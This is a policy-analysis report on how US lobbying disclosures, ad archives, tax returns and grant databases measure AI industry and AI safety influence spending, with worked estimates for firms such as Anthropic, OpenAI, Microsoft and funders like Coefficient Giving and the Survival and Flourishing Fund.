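A company's expense figure is a good-faith estimate. It covers staff pay and overhead, fees to outside lobbying firms, the lobbying share of trade association dues, and costs such as a chief executive's trip to Washington. Some organisations use the whole budget of their Washington office. Under the Act's definitions, which the form calls Method A, the figure leaves out state lobbying and the cost of placing ads that ask the public to contact Congress. Charities may instead choose Method B, and businesses and trade associations may choose Method C. Methods B and C follow the tax code and include state lobbying and the ads, so two groups that do identical federal lobbying can report different totals.

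### The published counts

Issue One adds up everything that a fixed list of companies and trade groups reports. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. (A subheading on the page says the money covers April to June, but the daily average only works for the full six months.)

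Anyone can check a total like this against the reports, but it depends heavily on which companies are counted. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Amazon spent $4.4 million in the first quarter. That amount can't be part of the $41.8 million, because the second-quarter amounts that Issue One gives add up to about $21.5 million, and its first-quarter count accounts for nearly all the rest. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) put that first-quarter count at $20 million. For 2025, Issue One's total was $71 million for eight firms, while *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives more than $105 million for 11.

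A company's total lobbying spending overstates AI lobbying for a firm like Meta, and adding up these totals omits spenders that aren't on the list. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, spent $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Bloomberg Government searched by subject instead of by company. It added up the fees in all reports from outside lobbying firms that contained AI-related words, and got almost $130 million for 2025 (*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). This method picks up small and unexpected clients, but it counts the whole fee even if AI was one of ten topics. The search terms also include broad ones such as "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that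 one small firm, Jeffries Strategies, gets all of its revenue from clients in AI or with AI policy issues. Those clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber, which also lobby on many other subjects.

The bigger problem is that Bloomberg Government leaves out companies' own reports, and so all of their in-house lobbying. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives Bloomberg Government's count of outside fees in the first quarter of 2026 as $772,000 for Microsoft, $490,000 for Anthropic and $330,000 for OpenAI. Each figure is just under a third of the company's total reported lobbying spending.

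Bloomberg Government's figures don't form a consistent series either. Its analysis for the first quarter of 2026 found more than $53 million, up 36 percent on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But it had earlier called the $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025 a record. These can't both be right under the same method, so the search terms or the set of reports probably changed. A chart that joined the two would show a jump of more than 40 percent in one quarter, and some of it would come from the change in method.

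Even a consistent word search would overstate the growth of AI lobbying if lobbyists started describing their existing work as AI work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had worked on technology policy had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported work on AI issues in 2025, 26 percent of the total, according to Moore. A few were included because they mentioned data centres or autonomous systems. The main advantage of this count over Bloomberg Government's is that it includes in-house staff. But a lobbyist who raised AI in one meeting counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Moore also cites a rise from 1,672 lobbyists to 6,110 between 2022 and 2025. The higher figure is well above 3,570, so it must count many people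 more than once, perhaps once for each client.

| Method | Published figure | What it overstates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add whole-company totals | $41.8 million, first half of 2026 | AI's share at companies with many interests | Everyone not on the list |
| Add outside firms' fees where a report uses an AI term | Almost $130 million, 2025 | Fees that cover several topics | In-house lobbying |
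| Count lobbyists who report AI work | 3,570 people, 2025 | People who barely touch AI | How much money or time AI took |

These figures can't be added together. Google's payments to an outside firm, for instance, could be in both of the dollar totals.

### One Microsoft report under three rules

Microsoft reported spending nearly $2.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Axios lists seven topics from Microsoft's report: tax, digital trade, children's online safety, software patents, cloud computing, copyright and AI in education.

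| Rule | Amount counted as AI lobbying |
|---|---|
| Count all of it | $2.4 million |
| Split it evenly by topic, counting only AI in education | $0.34 million |
| Split it evenly by topic, also counting cloud and copyright | $1.03 million |
| Count nothing unless the report names AI | $2.4 million |

The first rule makes sense for a company that does little besides AI, but it counts Microsoft's tax lobbying as AI lobbying.

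Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, a page in a lobbying database, uses the second rule when it ranks issues, dividing each report's amount equally among the issues listed. The equal shares are arbitrary, because nothing in a report shows that Microsoft spent as much on software patents as on AI. If Microsoft added an eighth topic to its report, AI's share would fall even if the time spent on AI stayed the same. The compiler also has to decide which topics are about AI. Copyright could well count, since lawsuits over training data have made it one of the industry's main disputes, and including both copyright and cloud computing triples the estimate. A compiler should count topics from the report's own entries, which are more detailed than a news summary.

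The third rule counts the whole $2.4 million because of one mention of AI. If Microsoft had described the same work as "digital skills", the rule would count none of it. The rule is useful for finding relevant reports, but it is a poor way to decide how much of each report's spending to count. Bloomberg Government in effect applied it to outside firms only, and so arrived at $772,000.

For a company like Microsoft, it is best to give both the full total and the even split, and to say which topics count as AI in the split. The full total is close enough for a company that works almost entirely on AI.

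The range is still very wide. Six companies in Issue One's second-quarter count spent about $18.7 million on lobbying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia account for $4.4 million of that, and even Nvidia lobbies on some other issues, such as quantum computing. The other $14.3 million, about three-quarters of the total, comes from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and the share of their lobbying that concerns AI isn't public.

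### Counting outside fees twice

A company that has its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside lobbying firms in its expense total. Those firms report the same fees as income. Adding up every search result for a company's name therefore counts those fees twice.

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* seems to have made this mistake. It puts Anthropic's lobbying spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million. But Anthropic's own reports come to $720,000 for 2024, according to the quarterly amounts listed by the lobbying database Legilist, and $3.1 million for 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Adding the Examiner's $210,000 for 2023, when Anthropic used an outside firm and hadn't yet filed its own reports, brings the total to about $4 million.

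Fees to outside lobbying firms account almost exactly for the extra $1.1 million. According to Legis1, another database, three firms had earned $1.02 million from Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting what they earned in 2023 leaves $810,000. The Examiner's figure for the last quarter of 2025 is about $280,000 higher than Anthropic's own, which brings the total to $1.09 million.

Using the company's own report whenever there is one, and ignoring the outside firms' reports, avoids the error. For a company with no in-house lobbyists, the total is the sum of the outside firms' reports. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five firms a total of $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and anyone who found only one of those reports would miss most of the money.

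Two smaller overlaps are harder to remove. A lobbying firm sometimes hires a second firm for part of a client's work. The first firm reports its gross income from the client and the second reports its own fee, so adding up lobbying firms' income can count the second firm's fee twice. Trade association dues can also be counted twice, because companies include the lobbying share of their dues in their own totals and the associations report what they spend on lobbying. Issue One's count includes two trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice, but they spent only $500,000 in the second quarter, so the effect is small.

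### Companies that file under several names

The opposite mistake is to leave out a company's subsidiaries. The legal entity that employs the lobbyist must file the report, and a parent company doesn't normally include its subsidiaries' lobbying in its own. Munis notes that Alphabet files through Google, YouTube and other businesses. That probably explains why published figures for "Google" and "Alphabet" differ so much.

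| 2026 | Google, reported by Axios | Alphabet, counted by Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $2.9 million | $4.13 million |
| Second quarter | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |

The Google figure alone leaves out almost a third of Alphabet's lobbying. OpenAI also appears under two names, OpenAI LLC and OpenAI OpCo LLC, which Bloomberg Government combined. However, a parent company sometimes files one report for several subsidiaries, so anyone compiling totals should check the registration before adding subsidiaries' figures together.

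Small differences in names can also lead to undercounting. Anthropic files its own reports under "Anthropic", while at least one outside firm lists its client as "Anthropic, PBC". Congress.wiki's page for "Anthropic, PBC" shows $240,000 across four reports, the latest from January 2026. A reader who took that for the company's total would miss more than 90% of what it spent in 2025.

Late reports can also change a total. Issue One added $740,000 to its count on 21 July, the day after the deadline, when a report from TikTok's American joint venture appeared on the Senate's website.

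### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025, for comparison | $0.36 million | $0.56 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Part of a combined figure with Nvidia | Part of a combined figure with Nvidia |

The combined figure comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published on 21 October, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

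The $7.5 million figure is probably too high. If it was a 23 percent increase over the second quarter, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but their own reports add up to $4.42 million.

The comparison with 2025 has the same problem. A 61 percent increase implies that the three companies together spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic spent $1 million that quarter and Nvidia spent $1.9 million, so OpenAI would have had to spend nearly $1.8 million. But the $1.02 million OpenAI spent in early 2026 was its highest quarterly total up to that point.

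The most likely cause of the gap of about $1.7 million is that outside fees were counted twice. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together paid outside firms at least $820,000, and Anthropic had recently been hiring more of them. Nvidia also uses outside firms. But outside fees would have had to rise quickly in the second quarter to explain the whole gap, so something else may have contributed.

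POGO's growth rate may be more reliable than its total, provided it made the same error in both quarters. Applying that 23 percent growth to the $4.42 million in the companies' own reports gives a rough third-quarter estimate of $5.4 million for the three companies combined. The expense line in each company's report, due on 20 October, gives the individual figures.

### Lobbying for AI safety rules

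Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, among other things, and outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating if he was including Anthropic when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

But counting all of Anthropic's lobbying as safety-aligned would be just as wrong. In the first quarter, its topics included Defense Department procurement and "acceptable use policy", which were at the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In the second, they included AI in health care, funding for an Energy Department programme, and export controls, which the Commerce Department had just imposed on Anthropic. Nearly all of the $3.53 million it spent in those six months went to lobbying on AI, but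 nobody outside the company can say how much of it was for stronger safety rules.

Lobbying by nonprofits that work only on AI policy is simpler to count, because a compiler can use the full expense figure from any report they file. Three of these nonprofits, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, support stronger safeguards. The compiler first needs to check which reporting method each group used, because a figure reported under Method B or C may include state lobbying and so overstate the group's federal lobbying.

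Public Citizen's figures suggest that groups like these are a small part of AI lobbying. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025, 91 were companies or business trade groups. The ranking does not measure spending. For the three nonprofits' combined spending to match the $2.22 million OpenAI spent in the first half of 2026, each would have had to spend about $370,000 a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic spent in early 2025.

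Some of the money in the AI totals belongs to neither side. According to Bloomberg Government, the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the music licensing group ASCAP spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did. The recording industry wants AI companies to respect its copyrights, which has little to do with whether states may regulate advanced AI, so this money should go on the unsorted line.

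Using whole-company totals also exaggerates the imbalance between the two sides, because it compares all of Meta's lobbying spending, including on privacy and children's safety, with the budgets of nonprofits that lobby only on AI. A fairer approach would compare the nonprofits with OpenAI first, then list Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft separately, each with its full total and estimated AI share. Anthropic also needs its own line, because its reports don't show how much of its lobbying was for safety rules.

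## Influence spending outside both reporting systems

Meta has spent more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington to tell viewers that data centres create jobs, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026). That is slightly more than it spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Meta can leave the ads out of every federal report if they name no candidate and it uses the standard method of counting its lobbying costs.

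Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) argues that this total excludes a very large part of modern influence campaigns, including social media influencers, advice from former legislators, and public relations.

### What the rules leave out

| Activity | Why neither report need include it | Exception |
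|---|---|---|
| Issue ads outside the pre-election window | They don't urge a vote, and airtime isn't a lobbying cost under Method A | Businesses and associations using Method C must include ads about federal legislation |
| Strategic advice | An adviser who never contacts officials, or spends under 20 percent of their time lobbying, isn't a lobbyist | A client with its own lobbyists must include the fee if the advice supports their work |
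| Trade association dues | The association is the lobbying client, not its members | Members that file their own reports must add the lobbying share of their dues |
| Payments to think tanks and academics | Articles, speeches and publications aren't lobbying contacts | Research prepared for use in lobbying counts |
| Polling and focus groups | Questioning the public isn't contact with officials | Polls prepared for use in lobbying count |
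| Events | A conference isn't a lobbying contact in itself | Lobbyists and their employers report the cost of events honouring officials, in a separate half-yearly filing |
| Gifts to projects officials favour | The money goes to neither a campaign nor a lobbyist | Gifts in an official's honour or to a presidential library go in the same half-yearly filing |

The exemption for publications and public education comes from the definition of a lobbying contact, which Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) summarises. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* explains the Method C exception, which applies even if an ad doesn't ask viewers to do anything.

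The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House count research and polling as lobbying if the work was intended, at the time it was done, for use in contacts with officials. A company should therefore report the cost of a poll it commissions for its lobbyists to show senators, but does not have to if it commissions the same poll for a press release.

The FEC's category of "electioneering communications" is also narrow. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, it covers only ads that run on broadcast, cable or satellite (online ads are excluded), identify a federal candidate, can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state, and air within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report them.

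Public First Action's July 2026 project for conservatives included more than $7 million of advertising and featured four Republican members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. One of them, Senator Tom Cotton, was up for re-election in Arkansas in November, so a television ad naming him there would have become reportable on 4 September. Another, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, wasn't on the ballot, so the group could have run the same ad about him all autumn without reporting it.

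Gifts are harder to classify. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the White House ballroom, one of Trump's priorities. A company with registered lobbyists would have to list such a gift in its half-yearly filing if the gift counted as honouring the president, but an investor with no lobbyists wouldn't have to file at all.

### Build American AI

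Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) in Leading the Future's network, launched in October 2025 to run issue ads supporting national AI rules instead of state ones.

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Eight figures" | Planned advertising by spring |
| November 2025 | $10 million | An announced campaign on television, digital and social media |
| Early March 2026 | $500,000 to $600,000 | Ads in Google's and Meta's archives that collected supporters' details |
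| 31 August 2026 | About $50 million | Cash the group said it had |

The first figure comes from Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), and the second from a CNBC story cited in Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. They probably describe the same money, since "eight figures" means at least $10 million. The "multi million dollar advertising push" in Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) was probably also part of it, so adding the three figures could count the same money more than once.

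Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used the archives to check the group's claim of 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The sign-up ads had 10 million to 12 million views, and if they produced nearly all the names, each supporter cost a little over a dollar. The ad spending in the archives is 5 or 6 percent of the group's $10 million budget. The group could still have spent the full budget, because the count covers one kind of ad on two companies' platforms and leaves out television.

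The $50 million figure, from Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), is more than the network's super PACs spent on election ads in the whole cycle. About $14 million of the super PACs' money is unaccounted for. Even if all of that went to Build American AI, at least $36 million must have come from elsewhere, presumably from donors giving directly to the nonprofit. Citation Needed lists the group's funding as "Undisclosed".

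The nonprofit said it would use the $50 million for advertising, research and local organising in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also announced Building the Future, the super PAC that later spent $2.51 million on South Carolina's Senate race. If the nonprofit paid for the super PAC's ads in that race, that part of the $50 million is already in the election totals.

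The group's tax returns would also show its total revenue and, on a separate line, its advertising spending. But the 2025 return covers only the group's first few months, and the data-centre campaign belongs in the 2026 return, which the group can file as late as November 2027.

### Estimating what nobody reports

Google's and Meta's ad archives are free and identify the advertiser, but each covers only its owner's platforms. Both give costs as ranges, so a total for hundreds of small ads can be very imprecise. Among US ads, Google publishes spending only for those that mention a candidate, officeholder, party or ballot measure, so a pure issue ad may be missing. White uses Google's archive for some of the ad data on Tech Influence Watch, but doesn't try to track dark money.

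Some compilers estimate spending from ad views. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, counted nearly 54 million YouTube views for ads from groups such as Virginia Connects, which the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, set up in eight states. Build American AI paid 4 to 6 cents a view for its sign-up ads. At that price, the groups' ads would have cost between $2.3 million and $3.2 million. This estimate is very rough, because Meta and YouTube count views differently and an ad that collects contact details may cost more to place than one that people only watch.

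Commercial trackers such as AdImpact monitor television ads and estimate what the airtime cost, but totals from the same data can differ several-fold. In August 2026, AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) put spending on data-centre ads at $7.6 million. About two weeks later, MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported an NPR analysis of AdImpact's data that found more than $45 million. AdImpact counted only broadcast ads and gave each ad at most three issue tags, whereas NPR included any ad that mentioned data centres in a race for governor, House or Senate. Democrats accounted for 73 percent of the spending in AdImpact's count, but the parties were almost level in NPR's.

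Most of the ads attacked data centres or tied an opponent to them, so neither total measures the industry's spending. Many of the ads also came from candidates and political committees that already report their spending.

Airtime is also only part of what a campaign costs. The Texas Tribune cited AdImpact's estimate that American Mission spent $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, the Texas congressional candidate. FEC filings showed about $747,000 in spending for him by late February. The difference could have gone to production, mailings, text messages or other ads. For a nonprofit's issue ads, there is usually no filing that shows the total spending.

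Broadcasters and cable systems post the actual prices of political ads in public files. The FCC's *Contract Data Form* (2024) records a Kansas order for 45 spots over two weeks, for about $3,000. The buyer was Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit that is separate from Build American AI. It later bought a six-figure round of ads supporting a single national AI standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Calculating the cost of a national campaign from these files would require adding up many small orders, and any missed order would make the total too low.

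Grant lists in other nonprofits' tax returns can reveal some of a group's donors, but not individuals or companies. Grantable's *Building America's Future* lists three grants to the group of that name in 2024, totaling about $1.8 million, so the group raised at least that much that year.

Leaked documents and unnamed insiders can reveal money that doesn't appear in any archive, but they usually describe planned spending, and the source chooses what to reveal. The "eight figures" for Build American AI came from one unnamed person familiar with its plans, so anyone compiling the data should treat it as a pledge.

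### Dividing an association's campaign among its members

TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, launched a $25 million advertising and education campaign called AI for America while Joe Biden was president. TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* names the association as the funder but does not break down the funding by member.

Lobbying records wouldn't provide the breakdown either. An association must name any member that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and helps direct that lobbying, but it doesn't have to give the amount. Instead of naming these members, it can often link to a member list on its website.

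Suppose an association with 100 members runs a $25 million campaign. Ten members are large AI developers, and together they pay half of all dues.

| Assumption | Share of each large AI developer |
|---|---|
| All members paid equally | $250,000 |
| Members paid in proportion to their dues | $1.25 million |
| The ten AI developers paid for everything | $2.5 million |

Each assumption is plausible, and the highest share is ten times the lowest. The total is uncertain too. TechNet described its first round of ads as a "six-figure" campaign, which is less than 4 percent of $25 million. If the association in the example eventually spent only $5 million, the range for one developer would be $50,000 to $500,000.

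A trade group's tax return can cap estimates of its total spending, but it doesn't show how much each member contributed. For example, ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* shows that this trade group spent $10.8 million in total in 2024, so it can't have spent $25 million on a campaign that year. Narrowing the estimate of a member's share would take a dues schedule or a record of special contributions, which usually becomes public only through a leak or a lawsuit.

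For an industry-wide total, the compiler can list the campaign once, under the association's name, and leave out members' dues. The compiler needs to divide the cost among members only for a claim about a particular company, such as what Google spends on AI policy, and should then show the whole range next to the company's figure.

### How much of it should count

The known campaign budgets don't show that most AI influence spending goes unreported. Build American AI's $10 million, Public First Action's $15 million and Meta's $6 million add up to $31 million, less than half of the $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs had spent on elections by early November. If Build American AI also spent its entire $50 million, the total would rise to $81 million and exceed the super PACs' spending. Adding a year of AI companies' federal lobbying would probably put reported spending ahead again. There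 are surely other, unannounced campaigns, so most of the spending could still turn out to be unreported.

Some of the unreported money also pays for ordinary speech or research. TechNet's first ad was about AI helping to solve large problems, not about a bill. The America First Policy Institute (2025), a conservative think tank, announced a three-year, $10 million programme to develop an AI strategy. Counting all such work as influence spending would mean also counting safety researchers' papers and, eventually, much university research.

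Political Law Briefing (2026) explains that, under tax law, a charity's research can argue for a position without counting as lobbying if it gives readers enough facts to reach their own conclusion and doesn't go only to people on one side. That is a reasonable test of a document, but it ignores why someone paid for it. A paper that passes can still be part of a campaign if the funder commissioned it for that purpose.

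The free-speech argument is weaker for paid campaigns that present themselves as public opinion. Transformer found Build American AI ads saying that "Congress must act now" and questioned whether the people who signed up knew what they were supporting. Counting the cost of those ads doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and it helps legislators decide how much weight to give a list of 500,000 names.

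A compiler should therefore count paid campaigns that take a side on AI rules or ask the public to contact officials. Research should count only if a funder commissioned it for such a campaign. Build American AI's ads for a national standard and Public First Action's ads for AI safeguards both meet this test. TechNet's general advertising for AI should go on a separate line.

Data-centre campaigns belong on the unsorted line because they concern construction, electricity bills and tax breaks, not whether states may regulate AI models. That line would include Meta's $6 million and whatever part of its $50 million Build American AI spends on data centres. The America First Policy Institute's $10 million programme would stay out of the total, and a compiler who includes it should spread the amount over three years.

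## Counting philanthropic money behind AI safety advocacy

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Election and lobbying filings don't record that money, because it goes out as grants to charities, universities and advocacy nonprofits. Much of it also funds work unrelated to AI, such as the work on malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals that the letter describes.

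Some funders voluntarily publish databases of their grants, in whatever format they like. Grants also appear in tax returns, which become available much later, but funders have less say over what goes in them. A private foundation must list its grants, and a charity must list those above $5,000 to other American organisations. A charity's return also shows how much the charity itself spent on lobbying, so the return is a good check on estimates built from grants.

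### The main funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The AI figures below come from the chief executive's letter and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

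| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Not given | Over $1 billion | On track for $2 billion |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | Not given |

No row in the table is labeled as policy. Coefficient Giving has a separate team for US AI policy, led by Caleb Watney, but these sources don't include a yearly total for it. The public database shows roughly $400 million in AI grants for 2025, about $50 million more than the $351 million in the table. The difference is not a reliable estimate of the policy budget, because the database omits some grants and may use different categories.

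The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025 and published an itemised list, so its grantmaking is much easier to analyse.

The Future of Life Institute both gives grants and campaigns for AI rules. Its most quoted figure is the $665 million it received in 2021, mainly as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. That figure doesn't show what the institute now spends on advocacy, which researchers can look for in its tax returns.

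Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, is a member of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for TechEquity to hold technology companies accountable and $3 million for a project on giving communities a voice in AI. Most of this money belongs on the unsorted line, unless a recipient also campaigns on safety rules for advanced AI.

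Some wealthy donors give through advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025. Its AI team supported US policy advocacy, among other things. Longview sends donors reports on its private AI fund but doesn't publish them.

### Sorting the grants

Funders' own labels are little help in counting advocacy money. In a sample of records from Open Philanthropy, the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes $20,000 in hackathon prizes, $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford, and $2.32 million for advocacy on global catastrophes. An $885,000 grant for AI safety research at the University of Texas is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so anyone filtering by the AI label would miss it.

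A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Look up what the recipient does. A stated purpose of "general support" reveals nothing, and funders use it often. Private foundations have a legal reason to, since they can't earmark grants for lobbying but can give general support to charities that lobby.
2. Put the grant in the category that best fits the recipient's main work.
3. Move grants on other policies to the unsorted line. Open Philanthropy's $240,597 for work on AI chip export controls is one.
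4. Count only lobbying and legislative advocacy in the low estimate. In the high estimate, add policy research, public education and fellowships that place people in government.

| Kind of work | Example from safety funders | Company equivalent | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Coefficient's $36 million for Redwood Research | A grant to a university computer science lab | No | No |
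| Policy research | Open Philanthropy's $5.4 million for Oxford | A gift to a think tank | No | Yes |
| Public education | $10 million for journalism about AI | TechNet's advertising about AI's benefits | No | Yes |
| Government fellowships | Nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows | Paying for a congressional fellow | No | Yes |
| Lobbying and legislative advocacy | Tallinn's $516,000 for Encode | A company's own lobbyists | Yes | Yes |

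The Redwood grant is a difficult case for the technical category. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the group investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. Legislators may well cite such findings, but both estimates exclude the grant, as they do other technical research.

The journalism money is harder to classify. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes the funder as close to the AI safety movement, but reporters may use the money for stories unrelated to legislation, so it belongs only in the high estimate.

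### One funder's 2025 grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists an amount for each recipient, and these add up to the stated total of $34.33 million. The table leaves out policy institutes that work mainly outside the United States.

| Category | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and legislative advocacy | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project | $1.7 million |
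| Polling and advocacy | AI Policy Institute | $1.6 million |
| Public education | AI Futures Project, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, CivAI, Center for Humane Technology, AI Lab Watch, Center for AI Safety | $7.3 million |
| Policy and legal research | RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Effective Institutions Project, The Future Society, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $3.2 million |
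| Fellowships placing people in government | None clearly identifiable | $0 |
| **Low estimate** | First row only | **$1.7 million** |
| **High estimate** | All rows | **$13.8 million** |

The low estimate is 5 percent of the year's grants and the high estimate is 40 percent. Most of the remaining $20.5 million went to technical research, biosecurity, forecasting and researcher training. Adding the institutes abroad, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the Simon Institute in Geneva, would raise the high estimate by about $4 million.

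The grant to the AI Policy Institute, which polls voters about AI and promotes the results, is the most disputable. Counting that work as campaigning would add the grant to the low estimate and nearly double the estimate, to $3.3 million.

The public education row is the largest and the least certain, because several of its recipients also do substantial research. Palisade, for instance, tests what AI systems can do and shows the results to the public and to officials. Classifying half of that row as ordinary research would cut the high estimate to about $10 million.

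The recommended amounts also differ from what recipients were paid. About $3.75 million of the high estimate was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. None of the low estimate depended on a match. The Secure AI Project had already received an advance grant of $520,000, more than the $383,000 the fund finally recommended, so the low estimate is $1.8 million when measured by money received.

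Neither estimate measures lobbying spending directly. An advocacy group also spends money on rent and reports, and a think tank in the high estimate may lobby a little. The recipients' tax returns and lobbying reports would narrow the range.

### What the databases leave out

Coefficient doesn't publish every grant it makes, and Longview doesn't publish grants from its private funds. Advocacy money may also move through a separate organisation, such as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which InfluenceWatch describes as the political arm of Moskovitz and Tuna's network. Anyone who searched only the charities' tax returns would miss the fund's grants.

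Some recipients regrant the money they receive. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and began making small grants in 2026. Adding the two organisations' giving can therefore count the same dollars twice. Leaving out BlueDot's grants avoids that, but may hide where the money ended up.

A project without its own charitable status often receives grants through a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. Tallinn's grant for the AI Policy Institute went to the Hack Foundation, and his grant for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy went to Rethink Priorities. Searching a donor's tax return for either institute's name could therefore turn up nothing.

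Multi-year awards can inflate the total for the year in which they are recorded. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a $28.675 million grant to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, under September 2025, although the money covers three years. Spread evenly, it comes to about $9.6 million a year. The grant also pays for technical researchers, training programmes and a governance team, with no breakdown, so a compiler can't assign all of it to one category. Awards in Coefficient's AI governance programme typically run for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*, a listing of the programme, so policy grants raise the same timing problem.

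Open Philanthropy described its database as covering grants and "impact investments" that it had recommended. Money invested may be recovered, and a recommendation doesn't prove that the money was paid.

Undisclosed grants make a total too low, while regrants and multi-year awards can make a single year's total too high.

### Claims of a coordinated network

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI's dangers. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried,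 the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

Weiss-Blatt put philanthropic funding for AI safety advocacy above $1 billion by adding the Future of Life Institute's $665 million to each of two earlier totals from summaries of public data. The earlier totals were $500 million and $883 million, and the new ones were about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Weiss-Blatt's post is saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*.

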